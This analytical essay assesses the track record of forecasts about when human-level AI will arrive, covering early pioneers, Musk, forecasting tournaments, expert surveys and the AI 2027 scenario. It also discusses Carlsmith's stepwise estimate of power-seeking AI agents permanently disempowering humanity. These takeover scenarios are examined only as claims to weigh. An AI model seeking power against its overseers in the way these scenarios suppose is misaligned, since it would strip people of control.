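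Researchers often grade a probability p with the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One bad score is little evidence of poor forecasting. If someone correctly gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, about one of them should still happen, and the forecast for that event will score 0.81.

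### Dates that have passed

Most of the famous early predictions came without a probability, so we can only mark them right or wrong. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. He also wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Many writers date this sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960.

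The context of Herbert Simon's prediction shows that he expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because machines would have a bigger advantage elsewhere. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level intelligence. The context softens Simon's prediction for workers, but not his prediction of what machines would be technically able to do by 1985, which proved wrong.

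The most extreme early forecast appeared in Life magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the intelligence of an average human was "three to eight years" away, and that it would then educate itself to genius level within months. Colleagues thought this too optimistic, and many told Darrach to allow 15 years. Like today's headline, the article combined a short deadline with a fear of machine rule. It has Minsky warning that if computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

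Minsky denied the forecast, and later said that Darrach had made it up. There are good reasons to believe him. According to Muehlhauser, a researcher on the robot described in the article said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, who also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It isn't fair to count the quotation as a failed prediction by Minsky, but he did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and that was wrong.

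I. J. Good, who came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his estimate had moved about 16 years later.

Musk's predicted date has moved one year later with each passing year. In July 2020 he forecast AI "vastly smarter than humans" by July 2025. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that records AI predictions, marks that forecast as wrong because the best systems of 2025 beat people on many narrow tests but did not surpass a single human across arbitrary tasks. Even surpassing a single human would be less than "vastly smarter than humans". In April 2024 his five-year forecast was for 2029, and by July 2026 it was for 2031.

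The claims differ, however. In 2020 Musk compared AI with humans in general, while his five-year forecasts since 2024 have been about all humans combined. His separate forecast for AI beating any one human moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. He was also more cautious before 2020. *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future* (Chirinos, 2022) reproduces a June 2017 post in which Musk replied to a survey that predicted machines would match people at every task by about 2060. He thought "2030 to 2040" more likely. So his date first moved earlier and then began to move later.

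A predicted date can keep slipping even when the forecasting is good. Suppose an event has a 13% chance of happening each year, no matter how many years have passed without it. The chance that it doesn't happen within five years is 0.87^5, or about 50%, so the median forecast is always "five years from now". The chance that it doesn't happen within six years is still 43%. But Musk's 2024 date came from extrapolating computing power to a certain level, and that calculation should give the same year whenever he repeats it. If the year keeps slipping, either growth has been slower or the required level is higher than he assumed.

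### The sceptics' forecasts

Early sceptics did much better than Herbert Simon and Minsky. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's methods in 1965, was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected machines to take more than 50 years to reach adult human-level intelligence, and nearly everyone else turned out to be wrong.

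Sceptics were also right in a more recent case. In March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who answered chose "in the next 10 years". That period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence.

Their worst result comes from a tournament in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how 169 people did on the first 38 questions to come due. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, both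 very bad.

On three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 7% to 20% chance, and the experts had given them a 21% to 44% chance. A 2.3% event sometimes happens even when the forecast was sound, but four surprises in the same direction look like a real underestimate. They are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because better language models caused most of them.

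The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of what the two groups expected. So technology does not always advance faster than forecast. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

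Forecasters have also overestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software. The best score was 72% when people made their forecasts. Some expected it to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 80%. The article considers faulty questions an unlikely reason. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The forecasters' error may therefore have had more to do with faults in the benchmark than with the progress of AI.

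The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on existential risk, so we can't use these scores to decide whom to believe about a takeover. A better test is coming by 2030, when the institute will check whether Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

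### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, forecasts by writing detailed scenarios. In 2021 he described how AI might develop up to 2026. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams, who does not believe superintelligence is imminent, thinks this scenario has held up surprisingly well and counts it in favour of those who do. That is impressive for something written before ChatGPT, but a long story without probabilities gives a sympathetic grader many chances to find something it got right.

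Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI has wiped out humanity by 2030. This is about as close as a serious forecaster has come to the five-year headline, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented it as plausible, not as their median expectation.

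Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's 2025 predictions. It found that the measurable ones had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the others were on schedule. The project was grading its own work, but the result was hardly favorable to it. At 65% of the pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 49 months, and superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029. This adjustment is crude, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over the research, and we can't infer from an early delay whether that speed-up will happen.

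### Asking the experts

Müller and Bostrom surveyed hundreds of researchers in 2012 and 2013, rather than relying on a few famous names, and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. No such machine had appeared by the end of 2022, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, since an event with a 10% chance doesn't happen nine times out of ten.

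A bigger problem is that people who don't take the subject seriously are less likely to answer a survey about it. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and got 170 replies. At conferences devoted to artificial general intelligence, 65% of those invited replied, compared with 10% of those invited from a Greek association of AI researchers.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tried to correct for this by asking 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, using the same definition. The AI experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2061 and the robotics experts' was 2065, which were 44 and 48 years ahead. Readers of a news article about AI, whom he also asked, gave 2039, almost the same date as Müller and Bostrom's. Enthusiasts can't explain the whole difference, though, because the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and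 Bostrom's survey gave 2050, more than a decade before Walsh's experts.

It is too early to call Walsh's result a failure, because even the dates his experts gave for a 10% chance are 2033 and 2035. But experts' opinions have changed a great deal since his survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 19 surveys going back to 1972 and notes that the dates moved later after 2016, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. They then moved earlier again. In the surveys run by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so a large change may have been reasonable.

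The answers also depend heavily on the question. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the same 2023 survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years after its median for machines that are better than people at everything. Putting machines to work takes time, but it is hard to see why employers would need that long. Many respondents probably had no consistent picture of the future. Rewording a question without changing its definition can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

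There are still reasons to pay attention to forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey, notes that long-term technical progress is often very regular and that averaging many people's forecasts makes them more accurate. It also acknowledges that political experts have done worse than crude extrapolation. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast did much better than the typical individual's but did not beat the program that extended trends.

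### Has AI always been twenty years away?

Sceptics like to say that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, and a well-known study seemed to prove it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions. It reported that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from anyone else's.

The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered and both authors accept. They had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction as a record of who was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by group:

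| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the groups differ, and people who work on general AI expect it soonest. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimistic. AI Impacts thinks the second effect makes published forecasts too early, and that optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version of this collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews. Patterns in such a sample may reflect who collected it more than how people forecast.

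After the correction, every group except "others" still shows some preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is near enough to be exciting, but far enough away that most people will have forgotten who proposed it by the time it arrives. Musk deserves some credit for forecasting only five years ahead, because people can soon check whether he was wrong.

### The shape of the curve

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they have different pictures of history, and that technical expertise can't settle the disagreement. People were extrapolating history into a sudden transformation long before computers existed. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that the pace of technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity"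 by 2025.

Kurzweil's best-known critic, Theodore Modis, replies that growth under competition always levels off. He expects an S-curve, L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and m is the time of the midpoint. Well before the midpoint, this curve is almost identical to an exponential, so early data fit both and can't show where the ceiling is. Modis ran into this problem himself in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it is now around 92%.

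According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon has to show that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that patterns in history stay much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They think that being certain of all this takes something closer to faith than to science. This is a strong criticism of Kurzweil, who traces his curve back to the Big Bang. It is weaker against a forecast for 2031, which only requires that a recent trend last another five years and that the limit to growth be far enough away.

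They also point out that belief in an early date can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it first. A frightening forecast could also persuade people to slow down, in which case the date may pass even though the forecast was reasonable when it was made.

### The latest forecasts

Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They warn that very few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody knows which method works best. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, which the researchers then checked and revised.

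Three sets of forecasts from 2026 show how much the predicted date depends on the definition. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, is about an "automated coder", which an AI company has when it would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a far more demanding standard. Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has two questions with different definitions, which have attracted about 1,800 and 1,900 people. The table also includes the 2023 AI Impacts survey for comparison.

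| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests, including a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general system, which must also assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
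| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The institute's dates apply only if most of its panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. The institute also says, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert is probably underestimating progress. That would not be surprising after the Olympiad. The Metaculus dates may be too early, because people who find AI exciting are more likely to make forecasts about it.

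Two of these dates fall within five years, and both are for abilities well short of human-level intelligence at everything. None of the forecasts in the table is about machines ruling people, so someone could accept the earliest date for each event and still think a takeover by 2031 is very unlikely.

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They suggest that people decide in advance what would change their minds. For example, those who expect a late date should reconsider if AI agents can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI does more than half of AI research. The first may happen fairly soon. METR's 50% time horizon is now apparently about a working week, and at its recent pace it would reach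 four weeks by the middle of 2027, though agents would still fail at half of tasks that long.

### Who gains from an early date?

Many of the people who predict superintelligence soon also sell AI. Musk owns an AI company, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it reported that its research was speeding up. An early date attracts investors and makes a company's product sound important. Warnings can also help a company. Fisher and Severini quote the AI investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of the people sounding the alarm of wanting regulations that would keep out new competitors. His investments give him his own interest in fewer regulations.

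Sceptics and safety organisations have interests too. Sceptics sell books and newsletters, and a researcher who has spent thirty years on another approach to AI has reason to hope that language models are not enough. Safety organisations raise money from people who are worried about AI.

We can't tell who is right from their motives. A commercial motive is a reason to check whether somebody without one agrees, whether the evidence is public, and whether the person said the same before there was money in it. Musk partly passes the last test, since he gave his 2014 warning before he had co-founded any AI company. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the same month that he signed a public warning about extinction, so a sales motive is a poor explanation for his view. People without a commercial motive can also be wrong. The superforecasters had nothing to sell, but their forecasts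 about AI were less accurate than the experts' forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Independence would help most with claims based on private data, which outsiders can't check.

### Multiplying the premises

Even a good forecast of when capable AI will arrive leaves most of the argument for machine rule open. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

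1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build agents that don't seek power in unintended ways than agents that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these agents do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
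5. They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's last step is about how bad the outcome would be, so we can leave it out when asking whether machines will rule. The first five steps together give 5.4%, and treating the first as certain raises that only to 8.3%. So on his original numbers, most of the doubt is about whether the agents would seek power and get it, not about when they will exist. His deadline was also 2070, and the chance that everything happens by 2031 can't be higher and is probably much lower.

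The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising the probabilities of the first five steps by 10 to 20 points each, to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%, makes the product about 21%, nearly four times as high.

Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won. The mistake was to estimate his chances at the later stages with almost no allowance for his having survived the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than we thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

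The same applies to Carlsmith's steps. If AI agents had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, our defences would be worse, or the agents more capable, than most people now assume. The probability for step 5 should reflect that world rather than today's. Carlsmith did state his probabilities conditionally, but it is hard to imagine such a world properly while estimating them. People are also reluctant to say 99%, so each extra step tends to lower the answer. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. As with the six premises behind the headline, some routes to the conclusion also skip a step.

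These are good reasons not to take 5% literally, but they don't show that the true figure is high, because people also make the opposite mistake. A detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* can seem likelier than they are for this reason, and so can "supercomputers will rule the world" when someone hears it as a single claim. It helps to estimate the answer both ways and find out why the results differ. A large difference usually comes from one or two steps, and people can then look for evidence on those.

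### Speed, scale and direction

Williams, writing in November 2026, tries to work out what a reasonable sceptic can still believe. He describes three views common among people who work on AI safety: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and the world will then change radically within a few years. He is sceptical of the three views taken together, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and this would be the largest and fastest transformation in history.

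However, he doesn't think any sceptical argument he knows is decisive. The best ones show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual than believers expect. They don't show that AI is developing in a different direction. He thinks sceptics therefore have to admit that the believers might be right, and that governments should take the possibility seriously.

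Williams is right about the best sceptical arguments, but agreeing on the direction of change doesn't help much with a five-year forecast. Herbert Simon correctly predicted in 1957 that machines would handle an ever wider range of problems, but his date for chess was 30 years too early. The prediction that machines will rule the world by 2031 is mostly about speed and scale, so sceptics who are right only about those are still right about the prediction.
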